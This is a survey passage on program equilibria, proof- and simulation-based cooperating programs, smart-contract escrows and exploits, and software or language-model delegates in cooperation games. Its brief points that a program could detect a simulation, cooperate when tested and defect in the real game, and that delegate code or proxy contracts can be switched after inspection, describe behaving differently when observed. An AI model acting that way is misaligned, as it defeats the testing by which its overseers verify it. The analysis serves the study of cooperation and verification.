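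Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. Because of the second condition, PrudentBot defects against programs that always cooperate. With unlimited power to find proofs, it cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot.

LaVictoire and colleagues expected all their results to hold for programs with limited proof searches, given the right parameters. But PrudentBot's second test often requires a proof that the other program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues wrote a version that uses the same limit for both tests, and they can't tell whether two copies of it cooperate with each other. Both copies cooperate if the necessary proofs are short enough and defect otherwise.

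Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the players could still end up there. To see which outcome is more likely, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight different programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. They used the payoffs from the disk-space example with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't change the game. Every population they started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, and in some only DUPOC survived. These results depend on which eight programs they included and what they assumed about the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

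### Running the other program

Row's program could run Column's and copy its action, instead of looking for a proof. But if Column's program did the same, the two would run each other forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability, e, of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program against the first program and copies the resulting action.

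When two copies meet, Row's program may run Column's, which may run Row's again, and so on. Each run has probability e of being the last. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies that action, so both programs always cooperate. With e = 0.1, each player's decision takes 10 program runs on average, or 20 for the whole match. The chance that a decision takes more than 50 runs is about 0.5%.

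Now suppose Column submits a different program, which cooperates with probability q against Row's. Row's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. Column loses 1 when he cooperates and gains 3 when Row does, so his average payoff is

1 − q + 3(e + (1 − e)q) = 1 + 3e + q(2 − 3e).

If e is less than 2/3, this rises with q, so Column does best by always cooperating, which gives him 3. If e is exactly 2/3, he gets 3 whatever he does. So when e is at most 2/3, always cooperating is a best reply, and no program can earn him more than 3.

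Choosing e involves a compromise. A larger value makes the program faster but also more generous to defectors:

| e | Average runs per decision | Payoff to a player who always defects | Row's payoff against that player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Row gets 1 − e against a constant defector, which is less than the 1 she could have guaranteed by defecting. DUPOC avoids this loss.

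Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. In his program, the simulated action takes the place of the previous action. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

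This repair is more robust to differences in syntax than proof search is. Row's program responds only to what Column's program does, so it doesn't matter how Column wrote it or how hard it would be to prove anything about it. Row's program would need only a sealed copy of Column's program that it could run without reading the code.

But Column's program must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, perhaps by checking the computer's clock, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Row's program would then always cooperate, and Column would get 4. Duclaux and colleagues point out that, in general, testing deters cheating only if a program can't distinguish the test from the real situation. In Oesterheld's model, Column's program can't do so because it receives the same input in both.

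The two repairs can also work together. Suppose Row submits DUPOC and Column submits Oesterheld's program. If there were a short enough proof that Column's program cooperates, Row's program would find it and cooperate. Column's program would then cooperate too, either outright or by copying Row's. Since such a proof would lead Column's program to cooperate, Löb's theorem implies that both programs cooperate when k is large. However, Column's program would usually have to run Row's entire proof search.

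### More than two players

Oesterheld's program can't simply run every other program when there are more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the process might then never end. With three players, each run has probability 1 − e of starting two more, so if e = 0.1, the process has only a one-in-nine chance of ending.

The programs can avoid this if each one runs one other player's program, chosen at random. That works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if e is at most 1/3, because a player who sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting too.

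Responding to a program's behaviour doesn't work when a player has to punish a particular person. Suppose player 1 can fine player 2 or player 3 for defecting, and his program runs player 2's program, which defects. Player 2's program may have defected unprovoked or to punish a defection by player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to fine.

The solution that Cooper and colleagues propose is for each program to imagine a repeated game:

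1. The program draws random numbers until one is below e. The number of draws before that one is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If there are no earlier rounds, it takes its planned first action.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, for each earlier round. It controls the random numbers these runs receive, which lets it place each run in the right round.
4. It looks at the resulting history and chooses its action.

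A run can only start runs for earlier rounds, so the process always ends. Player 1 can now see who defected first.

The number of runs grows very quickly if the programs repeat calculations. With e = 0.1, there are nine earlier rounds on average. For three players and nine earlier rounds, one decision takes 4⁹ = 262,144 runs, but apart from the first, only 27 are different. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the programs store and reuse their results. Without stored results, the average running time is infinite for small e, even though the process is certain to end.

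The payoffs these programs can support depend on whether they all have access to the same random numbers. If they do, they can support every feasible set of payoffs in which each player gets more than their minimax payoff. This includes payoffs that require a shared coin toss, such as 1.5 each for the two programmers choosing a file format. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, the result doesn't cover payoffs exactly equal to the minimax payoff.

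If each program has only its own random numbers, the result depends on the game. Row and Column lose very little, because in their prisoner's dilemma each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, the programs can support every set of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

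### Where running the other program falls short

In other games, a player can benefit from cheating only some of the time. Suppose Row has $3 and can keep it or send it to Column, which doubles it to $6. Column can then keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. If Row sends the money and Column is fair, Row gets $4 instead of $3 and Column gets $2 instead of nothing.

Row could run Column's program once and send the money only if it was fair. But if the program cheats a quarter of the time, it passes this test three times in four, and Column gets $2.25 on average instead of $2. If Row runs the program twice and requires it to be fair both times, Column's average falls to about $1.69, so he does better by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues use this example to show that their imagined repeated game can't support the fair outcome without shared random numbers, and so is not always the best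 design.

Taking more samples doesn't always help. In another of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two or three defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. If two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

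Any two pirates can hold the third to a payoff of 9, so Tennenholtz's programs can support an outcome where each gets 10. Simulation-based programs can't support it without shared random numbers. Suppose the other two use the imagined repeated game, and pirate 1 writes a program that defects three-quarters of the time. She can make it give the same answer in every run that is part of one pirate's decision, so that pirate learns nothing new by running it again. Each of the other two then has a three-in-four chance of seeing her defect, independently of what the other sees and of what she does in the real game.

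They can punish her by hiring lawyers or by defecting. Hiring lawyers works only if both of them do it, and they both see her defect only nine times in sixteen. If they defect, she can still get 14 because she is first in numerical order. Whichever punishment they use, she gets more than 10.6 on average, so she gains by cheating.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this limit applies to all programs that use each other's code only by running it, except some that could punish an opponent by never halting. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs therefore can't support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Which outcomes they can support is still unknown.

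### The cost of computing

According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computing than proof search. The search described above is very slow because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and a proof would probably be much longer. Oesterheld's program needs about 10 runs when e = 0.1.

Critch and colleagues reply that a program doesn't have to search in alphabetical order. If it checked the proof of mutual cooperation first, it would finish in a fraction of a second. They argue that proof search can be faster than simulation if it starts with self-fulfilling statements. They conjecture that two copies of DUPOC could reach cooperation on an ordinary home computer, and they invite others to build them.

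However, a proof prepared for one pair of programs may not work if Row and Column write theirs very differently. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that players have to trade speed against the freedom to write their programs differently. In practice, Row and Column might again need to agree on some details beforehand, though not on the exact text.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider the full search impractical. They proved theorems about what the programs would do, without running them. Their judgment is about searching through every possible proof, so it doesn't refute the conjecture about a better-guided search.

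Whether proof or simulation works better depends on the program. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but one can still run it. But if each program takes an hour to run, 10 runs will take 10 hours, while a short proof might give the answer without running either program. For programs that weren't designed to be easy to analyze, the case for simulation is currently stronger.

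Both methods have a further problem if the players must pay for computing. Suppose each run of Oesterheld's program costs its owner 0.01. Against a copy, Row gets 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 on average. If she submits a program that simply cooperates, she gets 2.99, because Column's program still cooperates with her. Two copies are therefore no longer an equilibrium, however small the cost. If Row did switch, Column could then submit a program that always defects and get almost 4. Two copies of DUPOC are not an equilibrium either, since a player facing DUPOC can avoid paying for a proof search by simply cooperating.

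The identical-text program doesn't have this weakness, because it defects against any other text, even one that always cooperates. Row would get 0 if she submitted a program that always cooperates to save computation. PrudentBot would also defect against such a program, but its second test requires more searching. In the idealized version, a player facing PrudentBot could avoid that extra searching by submitting FairBot, which needs only one proof.

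## Smart contracts enforced by a computer network

A blockchain can replace the trusted computer in a program game. It is a record of payments and programs that many computers share. Each computer keeps a copy, runs the same programs and checks the results, so tampering with one copy does not change the others.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when specified conditions are met. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, anyone can install one for a fee. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, point out that these contracts can call one another and that anyone can inspect them at any time. Nobody can change a contract once its owner has installed it, so Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, consider the owner's commitment to it as strong as the network's cryptographic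 security.

### An escrow for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Row and Column each pay a deposit of 1.5 into a smart contract, in the same units as the game's payoffs. The contract returns a player's deposit if that player cooperates and keeps it forever if that player defects. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Row defects | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

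If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and −0.5 by defecting. Once the deposits are in, cooperating is therefore dominant for both players, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. With both matching contracts and identical-text programs, mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

Defecting always gains a player exactly 1 in the original game, so any deposit above 1 is enough to deter defection. In the duopoly, each firm could gain about 56 by breaking an agreement to produce 15 units, so its deposit would have to be larger than that. Players who can't afford the deposit can't use this method, whereas a program game doesn't require one.

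The contract must also deal with a player who never pays in. If Row's deposit bound her while Column stayed free, he would defect and get 4. So if his deposit doesn't arrive by a deadline, the contract should return hers and leave her free to defect. She then loses nothing by paying in if he doesn't, and gets 3 instead of 1 if he does. But if there is a fee and each expects the other not to pay in, neither will.

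Both players have to agree on one contract here, like the buyer and seller in the real estate office, so they have no second text to compare it with.

### Reports from outside the network

The computers on the network can check a payment, but they can't detect whether Row has opened her disk. An outside source, which programmers call an oracle, has to report that.

An oracle that makes mistakes weakens the deposit. Suppose it misreports each player's action with probability γ. A cooperator then loses a deposit of size d with probability γ, and a defector loses it with probability 1 − γ. Defecting therefore costs d(1 − 2γ) more in lost deposits, and this must exceed the gain of 1:

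| Chance of a false report | Deposit must exceed | Average payoff from mutual cooperation at that deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 2.875 |
| 25% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 |

At 40%, the players do no better than they would by defecting without a contract. At 50%, the reports carry no information, and no deposit is large enough.

The contract could pay forfeited deposits to the other player instead of keeping them. The losses from false reports would then cancel out on average, but Row would gain 1.5 whenever the oracle wrongly reported that Column had defected, so she would have a reason to arrange such a report. Even without that rule, she would pay up to 1 for a false report that she had cooperated. Schelling's house seller had the same kind of opportunity when he could approach the third party to the buyer's bet.

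Consulting the oracle only in disputes reduces the burden on it. Schwartzbach designed such a contract for trade in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020). The buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller sends the goods. If the buyer accepts them, the seller gets the money. If he disputes the delivery, he must add a deposit, and the seller can either give in or add a deposit of her own. The oracle decides only if she adds the deposit, and whoever it believes receives the price and a deposit.

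Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give the result for an oracle that is wrong with probability γ, where γ is less than one half. If the deposits equal the price, anyone who departs from honest behaviour loses on average at least 1 − 2γ times the price. For a $100 item and an oracle that is wrong one time in ten, the average loss is at least $80.

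### Contracts that respond to payments

The players don't need an oracle if their actions are payments on the network. Gudmundsson and Hougaard study this case. Each player submits a rule that gives her action for every combination of the others' actions. She also submits a deposit that covers the most she might have to pay. A coordinating contract finds actions that fit all the rules, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

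A player in the prisoner's dilemma has only four such rules (always cooperate, always defect, match and mismatch), whereas a program game allows infinitely many programs. But the old ambiguity returns when both players choose to match, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a pair of rules by her favorite among the outcomes that fit it. When both players match, both players' favorite is mutual cooperation. If Row switches to always defecting, only mutual defection fits, and she gets 1. Both players matching is therefore an equilibrium, and no other pair of rules supports mutual cooperation.

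This assumption resolves the case that Peters and Szentes said would need a mediator. In practice, the coordinating contract would need code that picks the better outcome. As an alternative, Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention a selection rule that the players agree on beforehand.

This approach works well for shared investments. Suppose three players can each invest up to 10 in a project that benefits everyone, but each would rather let the others pay. Two of them commit to matching the average of the other two investments, rounded down. If the third makes the same commitment, all three can invest 10. If the third never invests, the contract can start the other two at 10 and apply their rules repeatedly. Their investments then fall from 10 to 5, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the third player can't exploit them. If they rounded up instead, their investments would stop falling at 1 each.

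The general theory is too permissive for larger groups. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that some set of rules supports every outcome of every game with four or more players, including terrible outcomes. Their proof relies on rules that ignore the players' interests, and it treats rules that no outcome fits as worse than any outcome. They therefore look for rules that never leave a player with less than she could guarantee herself in the original game. Matching meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma.

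### Removing moves from the game

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach have a more general model, in which contracts can also respond to other contracts. The model starts with a game played in steps. A player could write infinitely many contracts, but the other players care only about which of her moves a contract rules out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach therefore treat a contract as a "cut" that removes some of its owner's later moves. A cut must leave her at least one move wherever she has to choose, and it must remove the same moves in any two situations that she can't tell apart.

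Suppose Row moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and Column sees her move. She will cooperate if Column's contract prevents him from defecting after she has cooperated. The contract needs to rule out only that move, because he would defect anyway if she defected.

Choosing a contract becomes an extra move at the start of the game. Column plans two decisions, one for each of Row's possible moves. For each decision, he can keep both options, remove cooperation or remove defection, which makes nine possible contracts. Backward induction over all nine shows that the most he can get is 3.

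If only one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with that player as the leader. If both have one, the first contract can depend on the second, and economists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose Row installs her contract before Column does. Her contract makes her defect unless his stops him from defecting when she cooperates. Column gets 3 if he complies and 1 if he doesn't, so both cooperate. They also get 3 each if Column goes first.

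The split is equal partly because the model covers only definite actions. If Column's contract could randomize, it could answer Row's cooperation by cooperating just over a third of the time. Row would still get slightly more than 1, and Column would get almost 3⅔.

Contracts make both promises and threats believable. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player has a coin and can give it to the other, who can then trigger a nuclear war. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would start a war over it. If the second player can install a contract that starts the war unless he receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

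### How hard it is to find the best contract

Nine contracts are easy to check, but the number grows quickly. If Column had ten separate decisions like these, he would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 contracts. A player who installed her contract before his would have to plan a response to each. Even if she had only two possible responses to each, the number of possible plans would have almost 18,000 digits.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast algorithm for two-contract games in which everyone sees every move. It works back from the end of the game and records which outcomes the first player can bring about. She can force the second player to accept an outcome if she can credibly threaten him with a worse one. The algorithm's running time grows with the number of positions in the game multiplied by the number of possible endings, which is manageable for a computer.

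When players can't see all the earlier moves, finding the best contract can be hard even if there is only one contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove this by turning a known hard problem, finding inputs that make an electronic circuit output "true", into a game. The first player's contract sets each input to true or false by removing one of two moves. Two other players' choices imitate the circuit's logic gates, and the first player gets 1 if the output is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone who could quickly find her best contract could therefore quickly solve the circuit problem, which nobody knows how to do in general.

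The problem is in a class called NP-complete, whose solutions are easy to check but can take impractically long to find by every known method. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if everyone sees every move, and computer scientists believe that is harder still. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach conjecture that three contracts are enough to make a game in which everyone sees every move NP-complete.

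These results describe the worst cases among large games. Row and Column can still work out the prisoner's dilemma by hand, but someone who joins a market with hundreds of contracts may not be able to predict how the contracts will interact.

### Threats against an honest escrow

A contract designed to keep people honest can be exploited by someone who adds another contract on top of it. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can add contracts in any order. They prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can add contracts, it is also resilient when fewer can.

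They test two escrow contracts. The first, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. Suppose a file is worth $200 to the buyer and costs $100, and each side adds a deposit of $30. The trade goes as follows:

1. The seller publishes a hash of the file, which is a short number that a computer calculates from its contents and that serves as a fingerprint.
2. After both have paid in, she submits the file.
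3. The buyer accepts or disputes it.
4. In a dispute, the contract calculates the file's hash again. If it matches the published one, the seller gets her money and the buyer loses his deposit.

The buyer should accept a genuine file, which leaves him $100 better off. But the seller can first install a contract that sends a worthless file unless the buyer commits himself to disputing the genuine one. The buyer complies because he is still $70 better off after losing his deposit, whereas if he refuses he only gets his money back.

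The seller earns $100 either way, so she would do this only out of malice. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to hurt the other side. In this simplified version, a deposit above $100 would defeat the threat, because the buyer would rather lose the purchase. In the original version, where the seller can also submit garbage, they find the attack works however large the deposit is.

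Schwartzbach's own contract resists this attack. Under that contract, a false dispute goes to an oracle, which might wrongly side with the buyer, so the seller does not want to provoke one.

The escrow for the prisoner's dilemma is also safe once both deposits are in. Both players then like mutual cooperation best, since defecting brings at most 2.5, and Landis and Schwartzbach note that no threat can improve on an equilibrium that everyone likes best. The escrow is more vulnerable before the deposits are made. Column could install a contract that withholds his deposit unless Row first pays him 1.9. Row would end up with 1.1, which is still better than the 1 she would get without the escrow.

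Other games offer more to gain from attacks of this kind. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) demonstrates one in a pricing game between vendors. Landis and Schwartzbach also describe their earlier work on users who pay a network operator to record their transactions. The first user to install a contract can get her transaction recorded for free and make the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. This is cooperation among the users, who all gain at the operator's expense.

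A threat of this kind doesn't require interpreting the victim's contract. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the first contract need only check whether the victim has installed one exact text, which the person making the threat can supply. Two people who write cooperative contracts separately can't rely on checking for an exact text.

### Comparing contracts by their code

A contract on Ethereum can apply something close to the identical-text test. In *EIP-1052*, Johnson and Bylica (2018) proposed an instruction that returns the hash of any contract's code, and suggested using it to check whether another contract is one of a set of permitted versions. Ethereum has since adopted the instruction. A contract can also request its own hash, so it can recognize a copy of itself without Howard's trick with quotation marks.

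The hash covers the bytecode, the form of the program that the network runs. Programmers usually write contracts in a language called Solidity, and a compiler translates them into bytecode. Comments don't affect how the program runs, so one might expect two contracts that differ only in a comment to have the same hash.

By default, the compiler adds a hash of a metadata file to the end of the bytecode. The file describes how the programmer produced the contract. According to Solidity's *Contract Metadata*, this file includes a hash of all the source text, so a single extra space changes the bytecode. Renaming the source file can change it too. If Row adds a comment to her copy and Column doesn't, their contracts have different hashes and both defect.

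Programmers can tell the compiler to leave out the fingerprint, so that comments and spaces no longer affect the bytecode. Even then, two programs that follow the same rule in different ways will usually compile to different bytecode. Row's contract could accept a list of hashes, but as with lists of accepted programs, somebody has to examine each version in advance.

The fingerprint covers the whole source text, including instructions that run only once, when the owner installs the contract, and are absent from the code that remains. Sourcify, a service that checks published source code against installed contracts, shows how two contracts could use different instructions to set their owner and still leave identical code behind. The fingerprint exposes the difference. A test that leaves it out accepts more harmless changes but also some dangerous ones.

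### The same code with different behaviour

Two contracts with identical code can still behave differently, because a contract's actions can depend on data stored separately from its code. Suppose Row and Column install identical contracts, each with a stored setting that its owner can switch from "cooperate" to "defect". The code hashes will match even if one contract is set to cooperate and the other to defect.

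Upgradeable contracts use this separation on purpose. The Ethereum standard *ERC-1967* covers proxies, which are small contracts that pass every request to a second contract containing the rules. The proxy stores the second contract's address, and an administrator may be able to replace that address. This lets programmers correct mistakes without moving everyone's money to a new contract.

A proxy also lets Column pass Row's test and then switch to defecting. At first, his proxy points to a contract that cooperates with copies of itself. After Row's contract has checked the proxy's hash, Column points the proxy to a contract that always defects. The proxy's own code never changes, so its hash stays the same. Column no longer needs to deceive the computer about which file it is running, as he did when he displayed one program and ran another.

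The standard recommends that a proxy publicly announce every such change, and it puts the address in a known place where anyone can look it up. That helps people who are watching, but it comes too late for Row if her contract has already paid. She is safer if she lists only contracts that she has examined and found to have no replaceable parts or adjustable settings, but then both players lose the ability to correct mistakes.

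### The theft from The DAO

In 2016 such a mistake also tested the claim that smart contracts need no outside authority. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June an attacker drained about $50 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract* attributes the loss to a "recursive call" flaw. The flaw let the attacker's contract request another withdrawal before The DAO had recorded the last one.

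The network carried out these withdrawals as the code required. Fortune (2016) reported that there was no controlling authority to return the money. A group of friendly hackers therefore tried to take it back by similar means and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that takes effect only for those who install new software.

In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016), writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. In practice, the Foundation wasn't neutral, since its developers produced the new software, and Fortune reported that Ethereum's developers lobbied for the fork.

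The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, called it an "irregular state change", which moved about 12 million ether from a list of accounts to a contract from which The DAO's investors could recover their money. None of the contracts involved had provided for this. The fork didn't rewind the network's history, although Fortune described it as a rollback. About 85% of the miners, whose computers added new entries to the record, were working on the changed version.

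Some users who objected kept running the old rules. Their network, Ethereum Classic, never reversed the theft, so the same contract had a different result on each network. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced that the Foundation would put its resources into the version with the fork.

The people who run the network's computers enforce its smart contracts. They normally enforce whatever the code requires, but enough of them acting together can make an exception. Doing so took more than a month, and it happened only after a theft large enough to divide the whole community. Nobody would go to such trouble over Row's deposit of 1.5, so small contracts are in practice harder to override than very large ones. Row is in greater danger from a mistake in her contract, because the network would enforce it as written.

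### What a court can add

Courts can still deal with the people behind a smart contract. On 25 November 2021 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, advised the government that existing law can support smart legal contracts, meaning smart contracts that create legal obligations.

A court may then have to interpret code. Legal Futures' *Smart contracts* reports that the Commission proposed asking what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder". If a programming error made Row and Column's contract keep both deposits, the network would leave the money where it was. A judge might find that Row and Column had agreed on something else, but couldn't make the network release the deposits. The judge could only order a person to pay, which works if the court knows who that person is and can reach them.

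A network can also enforce agreements that a court might refuse to enforce, such as one between two firms to keep output low and prices high. The network would run a contract that fined either firm for producing too much, though a court could still punish the firms for making the agreement.

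## Software delegates that can inspect each other

A smart contract follows rules that somebody has written out in full. Row and Column could instead leave the decision about their disks to software that works out what to do. It might be a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Such software is also a delegate, but unlike a hired person it needs no wage, and the other side may be able to read, copy or run it.

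### An objective in place of a wage

Under a matching contract, a human delegate earns 0.2 for taking the same action as the other delegate. A software delegate doesn't need to be paid, so Row can program it to maximize a score that is one if the delegates' actions match and zero if they don't. If Column does the same and both delegates expect cooperation, each principal gets 3 and pays no fee.

The court no longer has to make Row pay her delegate, but it now has to hold her to the software she showed Column. After Column reads the software's objective, Row could change one line so that it defects. This would have the same effect as a secret side deal but be easier to do. Polo and Tedeschi's defense relied on secret payments being expensive, and a human delegate has to agree to the new terms and might reveal them later. Editing a file costs almost nothing and needs nobody's consent. The court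 would need a copy of the agreed software and a reliable record of what Row ran.

An instruction to maximize an objective is itself a program, since it takes in information about the other side and returns an action. It predicts what the other delegate will do and picks the action that scores best against that prediction. The other side's code affects it only through the prediction, so wording alone makes no difference, as with pay contracts. But two delegates that each expect defection will still both defect, and both will have fully carried out their instructions.

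### Telling the delegates to play a different game

A program can also check the other side's instructions and then give its delegate an objective. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) adds one command to the usual programming instructions, "play this game", followed by a table of payoffs. The delegate then plays that game as well as it can, and the principal needn't know how. The payoffs in the table can differ from the principal's real ones.

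In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can raise an army or send only its leader, and each can demand the desert or hold back. A country without an army loses 5 to a country with one, so both raise armies. They then face these payoffs:

| | Other country demands | Other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

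If both countries demand the desert, they go to war. Neither has an obviously right choice, so each leaves the decision to an expert, but two good experts could still lead them into war.

The countries can improve on this if each tells its delegate to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it gave each country −3, although it actually gives each country 1. The delegates now face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and in every other case it gets what it would have got anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement because it never leaves any player worse off, so nobody has to estimate how likely war was.

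Suppose each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average. With the new instructions, each gets 1.

The delegates have a false objective because, if they knew that a clash between leaders was harmless, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. That would be worse for a country whose delegate would otherwise have won 2.

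Neither country would leave its army at home unless the other did too. Each program therefore gives the new instructions only if the other program is analogous, and otherwise raises an army and demands the desert. A country that submits a different program gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium if the players would get at least their minimax payoffs by default. They suggest enforcing the instructions on human delegates through pay contracts that refer to each other, and on software delegates through smart contracts that set their goals.

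The argument holds only if the delegates never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and if they play two games with the same structure in the same way. People often fail the second condition because the name of an option can influence them, and a language model that reads the words "army" and "war" might fail it too. Software that receives only a table of numbers would meet it automatically.

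Sometimes one player can make the change alone, without the other committing to anything. In another example, two owners each send a robot to work on one of two projects, and the robots share a resource. Stealing from the resource always benefits Robot 1's owner, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which leaves both owners worse off. Robot 1's owner can publicly remove theft from her robot's options and adjust its objective so that it chooses between the projects as before. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and each owner's payoff is at least 1 higher than in the corresponding outcome with theft.

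*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) does not use the false objective. Each program computes what the two default programs would do. If the result would be wasteful, such as a war, both programs switch to an outcome better for both players. The paper calls this renegotiation, but it is part of the programs the players submit, unlike the secret renegotiation of a pay contract.

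### Learning agents that sign contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, also tested enforced contracts on software agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward. Before each game, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If none does, the agents play with the altered rewards.

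In their prisoner's dilemma, the contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator. With the disk-space payoffs, Row would then get 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and 2.5 by defecting against one. Against a defector, she would get 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is dominant, as it was with the escrow, but here the fine goes to the injured player.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can write detailed enough contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total payoff. Jackson and Wilkie found that players who promise each other payments can end up with an inefficient result. The results differ because Christoffersen and colleagues let only one agent make proposals. That agent can claim the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. If two or more agents can make proposals, efficiency is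 no longer guaranteed.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. One of them, Cleanup, has an orchard beside a river. Agents get reward for eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from the river, but clearing waste earns no reward. The contract lets agents give each other reward for every piece of waste they remove. The experiments compared contracts with three alternatives: agents that each learned selfishly, selfish agents that could give each other reward without a binding promise, and a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximize the total reward.

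In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes, while agents that learned selfishly or could only make gifts did far worse. Cleanup with four or eight agents was harder. The agents had to learn at the same time how to act under a contract and which contracts to sign, and an ordinary learning method did poorly.

Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training. The agents first practiced under random contracts to learn what each contract was worth, then learned which to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as the single controller in every case except a two-agent game of harvesting apples. Selfish agents did best in that game, where the two had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way. In a simple investment game, split training did worse than the ordinary method.

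The agents in these experiments could not break a contract, because the experimenters' software changed their rewards automatically. The experimenters also designed the possible contracts for each game by hand. In Cleanup, for example, the agents could decide only how much to pay per piece of waste, up to 0.2. The results show that selfish learners can find and accept a good contract if someone else designs a suitable type of contract and guarantees payment.

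### Language models with contracts and mediators

Language models can read a contract in plain English, so the same model can try many kinds of arrangement without special training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, pairing every model with every other. When the models played a game once with no added arrangement, they always defected, regardless of their size or whether they used step-by-step reasoning.

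The experimenters then added one of four arrangements:

- The same players repeat the game.
- Players meet new partners each round and can see their past behavior.
- Players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose public plan depends on who else has done so.
- Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

Contracts and mediators worked best. The mediator, like the flexible lawyer in the divorce example, can cooperate when both players appoint it and defect on behalf of a player who appoints it alone. Repetition worked much less well when the players kept changing partners.

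The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful models spread, cooperation became more common. This suggests that the arrangements gave the models a selfish reason to cooperate and didn't rely on kindness. But the experimenters again supplied the enforcement, by making the payments and carrying out the mediator's decisions, so the models never had to find out whether the other side's software was genuine.

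### Programs written by language models

For program games, the models must also understand code, which people have found difficult. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted programs that could read their opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three programs all ignored the code and played at random.

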